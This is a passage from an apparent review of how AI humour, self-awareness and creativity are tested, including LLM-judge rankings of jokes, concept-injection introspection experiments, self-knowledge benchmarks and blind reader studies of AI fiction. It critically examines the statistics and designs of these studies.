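AI jokes have also done well on stage. Kim and Chilton cite a study of live improvised comedy in which audiences only slightly preferred the comedians' own jokes to GPT-4's. However, the comedians chose and performed the AI jokes, so they deserve some of the credit. Working comedians who use AI tend to write the jokes themselves. Jon Lajoie, who makes popular AI-animated videos of a talking baby, says in Castanet's *Can AI ever be funny?* (March 2026) that AI "can't write comedy".

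Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers use *LLM judges*, language models that score the output of other models. Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, had nine models write jokes for the same prompts, and two LLM judges then compared the jokes in 25,200 pairs. From the wins and losses they calculated a rating $R$ for each model, such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}$$

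GPT-5 came first, winning about 84% of its comparisons. On one set of prompts it was rated 1,315 and the third-placed model 1,098, so GPT-5 should win about 78% of comparisons between them. The two judges ranked the nine models in almost the same order. But the tournament included no human jokes, so the ratings show which model the judges liked best, not whether any of the models was funny.

Ajayi and Mitra rejected several other LLM judges for favouring their own jokes, a bias that also matters when models grade stories. In a small trial, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each picked their own joke 87.5% of the time. Gemini's jokes won far less often, 63% of the time, when an outside judge compared jokes on similar prompts. GPT-5's result is weaker evidence of bias, because its jokes won 84% of the time with the outside judge.

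HumorGen, which Ajayi and Mitra had trained specifically to write jokes, came third. It has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), which is very small by current standards, yet it finished ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on that set of prompts. If the ranking is right, a model can be good at jokes without being good at much else. But the main judge, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, had also selected the jokes used to train HumorGen, so its ranking partly reflected its own earlier choices. A second judge that had no part in the selection also rated HumorGen above Gemini, which makes the result more credible, though that judge was also a language model.

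Ajayi and Mitra also trained versions of HumorGen to reason before joking. These usually ranked lower, apparently because they tended to explain the joke instead of telling it.

### How often judges agree

Three people checked the LLM judge's choices in *HumorGen* by each picking the funnier joke in the same 60 pairs. *HumorGen* reports "human agreement" of 31.7%, meaning that all three made the same choice on 19 of the 60 pairs.

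Now suppose that the three had flipped coins. They would all pick the first joke with probability $(1/2)^3$ and all pick the second with the same probability, so the chance of a unanimous choice is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^3 = \tfrac{1}{4}$$

or 15 pairs out of 60. The real judges beat the coins by four pairs, and three coin-flippers would do at least as well as they did about 15% of the time.

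The same figure also gives the average rate at which two judges agreed. All three pairs agree when the judges are unanimous, and only one pair agrees when they split two to one. The average is therefore $0.317 + 0.683/3$, or about 54%, compared with 50% for coin flips.

Ajayi and Mitra chose the three human judges, all master's students in computer science or AI, from 12 candidates, partly because they had agreed with one another in a trial. That should have raised the agreement figure, but many of the pairs consisted of two decent jokes, which makes disagreement more likely. The LLM judge matched the majority of the human judges on 58.3% of pairs. Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in eight, although Ajayi and Mitra call the result well above chance.

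They also report a more technical measure, Krippendorff's alpha, which should be 0 when judges agree only by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the LLM judge and the three people together it was 0.412, which they describe as moderate agreement. The raw votes suggest a value below 0.1. *HumorRank*, which reports 0.416 for three people on a different set of 90 pairs, offers a likely explanation. There, Ajayi and Mitra recorded each vote as the name of the winning model. The formula then estimates chance agreement as if a judge could have named any of the nine models, although each pair offered only two. If all nine won equally often, coin-flippers would score

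$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}} = 1 - \frac{1/2}{8/9} \approx 0.44$$

So if Ajayi and Mitra calculated alpha as they describe, a value of about 0.4 is not evidence that people agreed on which jokes were funnier.

Any pass mark for humour has to allow for this much disagreement. Suppose a machine passes if people prefer its jokes to a professional's half the time. As in the Turing test, judges who picked at random would also produce 50%, however bad the machine's jokes were. Jones and Bergen's pass rule would be even more lenient, since a machine that won only 24 of 60 comparisons would pass. Requiring all three judges to prefer the machine's joke would be too strict, because a comedian would rarely win a unanimous vote against an equally good one.

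The oogiri study has a better design because it included deliberate failures as a control. Raters scored these much lower than the popular answers, so as a group they could tell funny from unfunny, even though individuals disagreed. A test with controls like these, and with human jokes rated in the same way, could support a claim such as "as funny to Japanese readers as the average contributor to this website". Showing that an AI is funny in general would require many more audiences.

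## Self-awareness: what models know about themselves

Self-awareness looks easier to test than humour, once the term is defined, because a claim about oneself is often true or false, while people can keep disagreeing about whether a joke is funny. For example, if a model claims to know the capital of Burkina Faso, anyone can check by asking for it.

### Three meanings of the word

In the simplest sense, self-awareness means knowing facts about oneself, including the limits of one's knowledge. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asks a model whether it would persuade someone better by replying thoughtfully to their messages or by relying on its charm, wit and beauty. The second answer is wrong because a language model has no physical appearance.

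A model *introspects* when it reports on its own internal states and the report depends on those states. People know that they have a headache without being told, but they learn their blood group from a test. A model can likewise learn from its training to describe itself correctly as a neural network, which is self-knowledge but not introspection, because the model doesn't examine anything inside itself.

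Self-awareness can also mean conscious experience, such as how a headache feels. None of the tests below addresses this. Li and colleagues call awareness a practical proxy for consciousness because many researchers consider it a prerequisite, but a model could meet a prerequisite for consciousness without being conscious. Li and colleagues themselves recommend telling the public that today's models are not conscious.

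### Would an AGI need it?

An AI system that keeps a company's accounts has to plan around what it can and can't do, ask someone when it doesn't know a rule, and notice when a total looks wrong. It will do this badly if it cannot tell what it knows, however much it knows. Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, go further and count recognising the limits of one's understanding as part of "true intelligence". Some broader frameworks for AGI also list metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking, as an ability.

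*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) makes the more ambitious argument that a system could not keep improving itself without outside help unless it could form and use an adequate description of its own workings. Its proofs concern idealised programs, and it credits current models only with "quasi-introspection". No person has a complete description of their own brain, so the argument may identify a requirement for unlimited self-improvement, but not for AGI in the sense of matching people.

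Some definitions of AGI, however, leave out self-awareness. Gubrud said in 1997 that AGI systems need not be conscious, and Legg and Hutter's formula counts only the rewards an agent obtains. On this view, self-knowledge matters only when it improves results, so a separate test would add nothing that the results don't already reflect.

People's introspection is also less reliable than it seems. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) cites an influential 1977 paper by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, according to which people may sense that something has happened in their minds and then make up an account of what it was. If intelligent adults do this, accurate reports on internal states can't be a strict requirement for general intelligence, and knowing when to ask for help is a much more plausible one.

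### Anthropic's concept-injection experiment

Asking a model what it is thinking reveals little, because it can imitate the many descriptions of people's thoughts in its training data. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) addressed this problem at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He put a known "thought" into a model and asked whether it noticed anything.

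A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. The experiment had four steps:

1. Lindsey asked the model to "Tell me about dust" and recorded its activations just before it replied. He then subtracted the average activations for the same request about other words. What remained was a pattern that stood for dust:

$$v_{\text{dust}} = a_{\text{dust}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other words}}$$

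2. In a new conversation, he told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it. He asked whether it detected one and, if so, what it was about.

3. While the model processed the end of this prompt and wrote its reply, software added the pattern to the activations $h$ at one layer, multiplied by a chosen strength $s$:

$$h' = h + s\,v_{\text{dust}}$$

4. Another model graded the reply. To succeed, a reply had to be coherent, report an injected thought and name the right concept. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the word.

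The last condition matters because injection makes a model more likely to talk about dust. A model that had already mentioned dust for no reason could infer from its own words that something was wrong, just as an outside reader could.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials with 50 randomly chosen words. It raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, which is consistent with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, still far below 20%. The 20% figure comes from injecting at the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and at the best strength. Weaker injections often went unnoticed, and stronger ones overwhelmed the model. When "vegetables" was injected too strongly, it seemed to forget what it was and replied that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". In another failure, with "ocean", it said "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed"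 after denying that it had detected anything.

Lindsey tested two mundane explanations. Injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question, so he injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. The model might also claim to detect a thought only because doing so let it talk about the injected word. To test this, he invited it to discuss any concept it chose if it detected nothing. The success rate was 18% over 50 trials, almost the same as before.

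The two most capable models he tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did best, but among the others, more capable models did not reliably do better. Training after the initial stage of learning to predict text also made a large difference. Models that had been through only that initial stage claimed to detect an injected thought when there was none about as often as they correctly identified a real one. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their success rates don't show what the best models can do now.

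### Noticing a change and knowing what it is

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* repeated the experiment with two of the largest open models, whose inner workings anyone can inspect. They too could detect injections, but their wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept. The most common wrong guess was "apple". The paper argues that these models detect only that something has changed, and that when they name the right concept, it is because the injection has made them more likely to say that word. Lindsey's rule that detection must come first does not exclude this, since a model could detect a disturbance, report it, and then say whichever word was most likely.

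Evidence from another open model is harder to fit to this account. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a version of Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and asked about them later. At first the model reported only 0.3% of injections. After the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, this rose to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6%. Its answers also carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected, about a third of the $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits needed to identify nine equally likely concepts perfectly. Some of that information could come from the injection still making certain words more likely when the model answered.

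*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined the internals of open models during the task and found that detecting an injected concept and naming it rely on largely different mechanisms, with those for naming in later layers. A model may therefore be good at one and bad at the other, which a single success rate would not show.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect injections but questions whether this is knowledge of their own states. A car's warning light comes on when the oil pressure falls, but nobody thinks the car knows itself. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) replies that detection counts as introspection if the internal change causes the report by an internal route and the report doesn't just translate the change directly into words. The disagreement is largely about what counts as introspection. Noticing that something is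 off could help an AGI catch its own errors, but people usually mean much more than that by knowing one's own mind.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) introduced Introspect-Bench, a benchmark that tests models without tampering with them. If a model has some private access to itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than other models can. The benchmark's 796 items cover four tasks, and models must predict without writing out any reasoning first. The table gives the range of scores for the ten models the paper names.

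| Task | What the model has to do | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Say which word will come at a given place, from first to tenth, in its own answer | 38–60% |
| Ethical dilemmas | Predict which option it would choose after reasoning at length | 54–70% |
| Prompt reconstruction | Work out which of five versions of a question produced its answer | 36–61% |
| Clues | Write ten indirect clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a secret word | 91–99% |

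Grok 4.1 Fast had the highest average score, mostly because of prompt reconstruction, while the older Llama 3.3 70B scored highest on the word and dilemma tasks. Every model scored above 90% on the clue task, which leaves little room for improvement. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time.

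A model could have this advantage without knowing anything about itself. If asked for the third word of its answer, it can start composing the answer internally and report the third word. The advantage would then come from being the model that gives the answer, since another model using the same method would compose a different answer and get a different word.

Naphade and colleagues tried to deal with this in the dilemma task by also asking for the model's immediate choice. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer than its immediate choices to what it decided after reasoning, so it was not simply reporting those choices. To find the cause, they examined a Qwen model, which spread its attention more evenly over the text of the dilemma when asked to predict its own decision. They think this led to a broader and more careful analysis. If so, the model may have made its prediction by analysing the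 dilemma more carefully rather than by using any knowledge of itself.

### Reports that are right for the wrong reason

A self-report may be correct without being based on the state it describes. For example, someone may say they prefer quiet washing machines only because most people do, and happen to be right about themselves. A model trained on millions of such statements could often give correct self-reports in the same way.

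Concept injection is one answer to this objection. It changes only the model's internal state and keeps the question the same, so any difference in the replies must come from that state. But Lindsey acknowledges that injection puts a model in an unnatural situation. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) looked for the same causal link in something a model had learned through training.

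They trained models to choose on behalf of fictional characters. One was Gregor Samsa, the man who turns into an insect in Kafka's story, who had to choose between washing machines that differed in five attributes, including noise and price. The researchers gave each character a random weight $p_i$ for each attribute and calculated the value of a machine $x$ as

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,\frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

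where $a_i^{\min}$ and $a_i^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values of that attribute. The training data recorded which machine Samsa chose but never mentioned the weights. Because the weights were random, common sense about washing machines was no help. In separate conversations, Atkinson and colleagues asked the model to state the weights, and compared its answer with the weights that its own choices implied.

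A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters learned to follow the intended weights in its choices before it could report accurately on those choices. Early in training, the correlation between its choices and the intended weights was already 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only about 0.25. Later these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to give reports.

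Atkinson and colleagues made 32 pairs of models to test whether the same machinery produced both the choices and the reports. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. The researchers measured how much each newly trained component contributed to each task, then compared the two patterns on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08, so the accurate reporters relied on more similar components for the two tasks.

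This is good evidence that one can study the causes of a self-report without assuming that the report is true, but it is not yet a general test. All the accurate reporters started from the later stage of training and all the inaccurate ones from the earlier stage, so the two groups differed in training as well as accuracy. A sceptic could also say that the model had learned about Gregor Samsa's tastes rather than about itself.

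### Testing the limits of knowledge

AwarenessBench uses 14,381 questions to test 15 abilities, which Li and colleagues group into metacognition, self-awareness, social awareness and situational awareness. Some of these abilities, such as understanding other countries' customs, have little to do with knowing oneself.

Its test of knowledge limits has two rounds. The model first answers a very hard exam question, then says yes or no when asked whether it thinks it knows how to solve the problem. It gets credit if it was right and says yes, or was wrong and says no:

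$$s = \frac{N_{\text{right, yes}} + N_{\text{wrong, no}}}{N_{\text{all}}}$$

This score is hard to interpret on its own. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly can score 80% by always predicting that it will be right, without distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it can't. A model that answers 20% correctly can get the same score by always predicting that it will be wrong. A model that is right half the time scores only 50% if it makes the same prediction every time, so the test can penalise middling models.

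In a related task, a model states how confident it is in each answer, from 0 to 100%. It scores well if, for example, the answers it is 70% sure of are right about 70% of the time. This has a similar loophole, because a model that is right 70% of the time overall can score perfectly by always claiming to be 70% sure.

Li and colleagues tested 18 models, none newer than 2025, whose overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100. They also gave 153 of the questions to 36 people, including engineers, PhD students and high-school students. On those questions, the best model scored 66.8, compared with 66.7 for the engineers, 65.8 for the PhD students and 62.7 for the high-school students. The median model scored 57.9.

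The models were weakest at self-awareness, where even the lowest-scoring group of people beat the median model by 50.6%. But Li and colleagues left two of the four self-awareness tasks out of the comparison because they made no sense for people. For one of the remaining two, recognising one's own writing, they fixed the human score at 100% after a pilot, so part of the gap comes from a score they assigned.

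They conclude that awareness is a distinct capability, which better language skills or reasoning don't necessarily improve. Their main example is DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, which had nearly the same rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The two models' awareness scores differed by 24.2, which must be a percentage rather than points, since the best and worst of the 18 models were only 20.3 points apart. But larger and more advanced models generally scored higher, so awareness and general capability seem to be related, though too loosely for one to be used as a measure of the other.

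### Guessing rates and what they say about capability

Newer models differ strikingly in what they do when they don't know something. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from a firm that tests AI models independently, asks factual questions on subjects such as law, health and software, and lets a model decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is in effect a guessing rate:

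$$\text{guessing rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{declined}}$$

The rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of withholding one. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had measured 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting, on an earlier version of the test.

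Answering more questions correctly does not seem to stop a model from guessing at the rest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, 68%, but its net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) was only 46. It must therefore have answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which is about 69% of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. By the same arithmetic, it answered only about 59% of the questions correctly, but under 5% wrongly.

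A low guessing rate also doesn't require much knowledge, since a program that declined every question would score 0%. In September, on the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B.

Developers can also change the guessing rate without changing much else. The rate fell from 92% in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, while Artificial Analysis found only a modest rise in accuracy. Kale and Dhami improved self-knowledge directly in two small models. Each model invented tasks and judged eight times whether it could do each one, and training rewarded it when its judgements agreed. After 30 rounds, one model's score on a test of self-knowledge had risen from 34% to 43%, and the other's from 39% to 48%. Consistent judgements can still be wrong, but both models also got better at recognising unanswerable questions in an outside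 test.

A guessing rate depends both on how well a model can tell what it knows and on how readily it answers when in doubt, so the 51% and the 4% are not direct measures of self-knowledge. GPT-6 Astra may have had good internal signs that it was unsure and answered anyway. Gemini 4 Argon may have declined many questions that it would have got right, which would not have raised its guessing rate.

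Whether a model has no doubts or has doubts that never affect its answers hardly matters to someone who wants to use it, but it matters a good deal to someone asking whether it has an ability that AGI requires. A test could separate the two cases by asking the model how sure it is, then making it answer every question, including those it would otherwise skip. If its answers were right much more often when it said it was sure than when it said it wasn't, it would know something about the limits of its knowledge, however often it normally guesses.

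## Creativity: divergent-thinking tests and creative writing

A story has no right answer, so tests of creativity can't score it the way researchers check a model's claims about its own knowledge, by testing that knowledge. Most start from the definition that Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger called standard in 2012, that a creative idea is both new and fitting. For example, building a wall isn't a creative use for a brick because it isn't new, and neither is using the brick as a telephone, because it doesn't work.

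The main argument for treating creativity as a mark of general intelligence is that a system can't produce a new idea from memory, as it can the answers to an exam. The idea must also suit the situation, and judging that requires understanding the situation. The argument is weaker than it looks, because a new idea can be a small variation on old ones, and people also build on what they have read.

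### The Lovelace Test

In 1843 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci turned her remark into a test in 2001. A machine passes if it produces something through a process it can repeat, and its designer cannot explain how it did so.

*The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) reports the objection that no machine could ever pass the original Lovelace Test, because anyone able to build the machine could eventually explain its output. Language models present almost the opposite problem, because their makers usually can't explain in detail why a model wrote one sentence and not another, whether the sentence is dull or original.

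In Riedl's own version, a judge chooses a type of work for the machine to produce and sets conditions for it. His example is a love story with an alien kidnapping, in which the boy is taken and his girlfriend and a talking cat have to rescue the world. A referee rejects any condition that an average person could not meet. The work must satisfy the conditions but need not be good. The judge adds a condition each round until the machine fails, and the machine's score is the average number of rounds it passes across judges.

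Riedl argued that inventing stories takes common sense, planning and an understanding of what other people think and feel, and that freely chosen conditions prevent a machine from looking up the answer. No story generator could pass in 2014, but any leading chatbot can now write the story about the talking cat in seconds. Riedl set no pass mark, however, so his test can be used to rank systems but not to determine when one has become intelligent.

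### Naming unrelated words

Psychologists more often test *divergent thinking*, which means producing many varied ideas from one starting point. In the Alternative Uses Task, for example, people think of unusual uses for a common object, and raters score them. Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021), in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, introduced a quicker test that needs no raters, the Divergent Association Task (DAT). People name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A program turns each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, according to the words that appear near it on billions of web pages. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar vectors. The first seven valid words form 21 pairs, and the score is the average distance between the words in each pair, multiplied by 100:

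$$\text{DAT} = \frac{100}{21} \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - \cos(v_i, v_j)\big)$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector of word $i$. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and decreases as the angle between them grows.

Three words are enough to show the method. On this scale, Olson and colleagues give a distance of 50 between "bag" and "shoes", 81 between "bag" and "office", and 79 between "shoes" and "office". If someone replaces "shoes" with "bee", which is 77 from "bag" and 90 from "office", the average rises:

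$$\frac{50 + 81 + 79}{3} = 70 \qquad\qquad \frac{77 + 81 + 90}{3} \approx 83$$

Most people score between 65 and 90 on the DAT. In two groups of participants, the correlation between DAT scores and originality on the Alternative Uses Task was about 0.3, so the DAT seems to measure something loosely related to creativity in people.

### How models compare with people

In an early comparison, GPT-4 outscored 151 people on the DAT and two other tests of divergent thinking. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, a review of such research, advises treating the size of that lead as an upper limit, because the tests are older than the models and may have been in their training data.

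*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared models released between January 2023 and June 2025 with 100,000 people. Several models beat the human average. With its randomness setting turned up, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of people. But the more creative half of the people averaged higher than any model.

That last result is less reassuring for humans than it sounds, because the researchers picked the top half by the same scores they then compared. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is higher than about 79% of all scores, so a model could outscore three-quarters of people and still score below that average.

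Other comparisons contradict one another, which *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) attributes mainly to differences in method. The results also depend on which people the models are compared with. The average human score was about 77 in the study of GPT-4 and 151 people, but about 81 among the 26,585 people in Zhuo, Tong and colleagues' *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (2026). A model that scored 79 would therefore beat the human average only in the first study.

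### Random words do better still

The DAT scores the distance between words without measuring their fit. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, January 2026) tested lists of nouns drawn at random from a dictionary database. Under a newer method of measuring distance, the random lists scored higher than every family of models tested. Most models also did better when told to maximise their DAT score than when given the usual instructions.

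The DAT can still be a good test for people, because they can't easily pick words at random from a whole dictionary. A person who names seven distant words has probably had to search their memory and reject obvious associations. A computer can get the same score without doing either, so evidence that the test is valid for people doesn't show that it is valid for machines.

Nakajima and colleagues proposed a version in which the ten words must also relate to a cue. Given "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash answered with words such as "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". A model qualifies if its words are, on average, closer to the cues than random words are, and its score is then how far its words are from one another. Smaller models often scored highest, while larger ones kept closer to the cue. Every model qualified, and once a model had qualified, a closer fit did not raise its score. The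 ranking therefore favours models whose words are as far from the cue as the rule allows, which is not obviously what people mean by creativity.

### Bigger models follow instructions better, but are their ideas more varied?

Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, measured variety and fit separately. One of their three sets of tasks consists of practical problems to solve with everyday objects. At each step of a solution, a model proposed ten ways to continue, and a program grouped together those that meant the same thing. If $P(C_i)$ is the probability of group $i$, the variety of the ideas is

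$$H = -\sum_i P(C_i) \log P(C_i)$$

which is zero if all ten proposals amount to the same idea. A panel of LLM judges then scored the finished solution from 0 to 1 for whether it was feasible, safe and effective. The table shows five of the fourteen models.

| Model | Variety of ideas | Quality of solution |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 2.19 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.13 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.08 | 0.51 |
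| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.02 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o | 2.08 | 0.63 |

Larger and newer models solved the problems better, but their ideas were no more varied. Tan and colleagues suggest that training rewards correct solutions and does little to widen the search for them. A simpler explanation may be that the scale left little room for improvement. With natural logarithms, ten proposals can score at most $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, and even the weakest models were already near that maximum.

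Zhuo and colleagues did find that variety increases with size, though by less and less. They gave the DAT to 35 models with between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters, and also had them write film plot summaries. The two studies are compatible, because most of the gain may come before a model reaches 7 billion parameters, the size of the smallest model in the table. That is 500 times the size of the smallest model Zhuo and colleagues tested.

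### Are models becoming alike?

A model can give varied answers that are still the same as every other model's. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* with 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model did the Alternative Uses Task for ten objects and answered 100 open-ended requests from real users. The researchers then measured how much the answers differed in meaning between models from different companies, comparing only models released at around the same time.

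On the Alternative Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 among the earliest models to below 0.40 among the latest. On the users' requests it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different selections of models, and the trend was downward every time.

This convergence doesn't show that models are becoming less creative, although Patel and colleagues take it as a sign that they are. If every company's model improved and found the same excellent use for a shoe, the distance would shrink too. The researchers also compared each list of uses as a single block of text, so some of the convergence could come from models adopting a similar length and layout.

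### Who decides what is creative?

Distances between words or answers are a poor measure of a story's quality. Many researchers use LLM judges to rate stories, but these ratings reflect slightly different criteria from people's.

In *Why Large Language Models and Humans Converge and Diverge in Evaluating Creativity*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked six models to rate the importance of 26 standards that earlier research had found people use to judge creativity. On average, the models rated 17 of them as important, ranging from 11 for Gemini to 20 for GPT and Grok. They rated novelty highest and most social and commercial context, such as whether a product was fashionable or had a well-known brand, as unimportant.

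The models and three trained raters then scored 1,103 ideas. The models' average score correlated moderately with the raters' (0.50). In a further experiment with 1,195 people and 15 products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, information about a product's context changed people's ratings but hardly affected the models'. This makes the models a poor substitute for asking people, even though ignoring context could be an advantage, since a famous brand doesn't make an idea more original.

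The mismatch is worse with stories. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compares 100 stories people had posted on a Reddit writing forum with 100 by five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Readers who did not know which were which rated them from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities. The human stories averaged 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

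An LLM judge gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity, so its scores could not separate the good AI stories from the bad ones. The human stories averaged 4.90. The judge's ratings of how surprising the human stories were had almost no relation to the readers' ratings. Formulas did no better. One, the Creativity Index, measures how much of a text's wording already appears on the web, and it had a correlation of just 0.07 with the readers' creativity ratings.

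Tutone and colleagues conclude that no automated score they tried can reliably replace human readers. They used only one judge model, and a stronger one might do better. Readers also disagree among themselves, which limits how closely any score could match their ratings. For now, a high automated creativity score is weak evidence that people would find the work creative.

### When readers preferred the machine

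The best evidence on creative writing therefore comes from experiments with human readers. These readers must not know who wrote what, because people judge the same text to be less authentic and enjoyable when they think AI helped write it (University of Michigan, *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, 2026).

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran the most demanding of these experiments. They recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. The writers and three AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Readers saw a human and an AI passage side by side, without knowing which was which, and chose which was better written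 and which was closer to the author's style. The readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

In the first condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the same instructions as the writers. In the second, the researchers *fine-tuned* GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of one author at a time, for 30 of the authors. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

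| Readers | Question | AI with instructions only | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFA writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| MFA writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers | Better written | 57% | 70% |
| General readers | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues mainly report odds ratios, from which the first column of percentages follows. These ratios can make the results look more lopsided than they were. For example, the ratio of 8.16 for the experts' judgements of style after fine-tuning means that they chose the AI about three times out of four.

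The experts seem to have changed their minds because fine-tuning removed habits they disliked, such as clichés. An AI-text detector recognised 97% of the passages written from instructions alone but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The experts agreed with one another fairly well, but the general readers, like the judges of jokes, hardly agreed at all.

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), general readers tended to explain their preferences by whether a passage flowed and was easy to follow, whereas the experts discussed voice, imagery and the inner lives of characters. When the writers learned afterwards that they had preferred AI passages, many said they no longer trusted their own judgement.

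*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) surveys earlier studies, most of which found that ordinary readers often like AI writing while experts prefer professional writers. The fine-tuning experiment shows that AI can overcome the experts' preference. GPT-4o is an old model, and with plain instructions it did no better than ELIZA in Jones and Bergen's Turing test. If it could beat trained writers at this task, writing a fine literary passage is not one of the last things AI will learn to do. The result does not show general intelligence either, since training on one novelist's books makes a model better at imitating that novelist and at little else.

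The task was narrow, however. The passages were about a page long, and the writers had to imitate someone else, although their degrees had encouraged them to find their own voice. Critics made a similar complaint about a *New York Times* quiz that set short passages by Claude Opus 4.5 against ones by Cormac McCarthy, Hilary Mantel and others. According to SmarterX, the writer Ben Mauk objected that literature doesn't work one paragraph at a time. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read called the quiz "deeply defective" but thought most people would struggle to spot well-prompted AI prose.

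Chakrabarty and colleagues kept the passages short partly because the models of the time could not keep a plot coherent over thousands of words without human help. Writing a whole book could therefore still be a test that AI passes late. One bet about AI requires books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, a standard that hardly any well-educated adult could meet.

### One good story or many different ones

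A single good story is weak evidence of creativity, because it may be the best of a hundred attempts or a close copy of something the reader hasn't seen. A varied body of work is harder to produce by luck or copying, and models look worse by this standard. In a study by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues, "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists of unrelated words, while the most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in 1.4%.

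That comparison is unfair, though, because it sets hundreds of answers from one model against answers from thousands of people. If someone asked the same person for ten unrelated words 500 times and wiped their memory after each answer, that person would probably keep returning to a few favourites too. The repetition shows that one model is less varied than a population, which is a good reason to worry about millions of people taking their ideas from it. Patel and colleagues cite a study in which writers with access to AI ideas wrote better stories that were also more alike. But no individual person is as varied as a population, so a test of AGI should not require that much variety.

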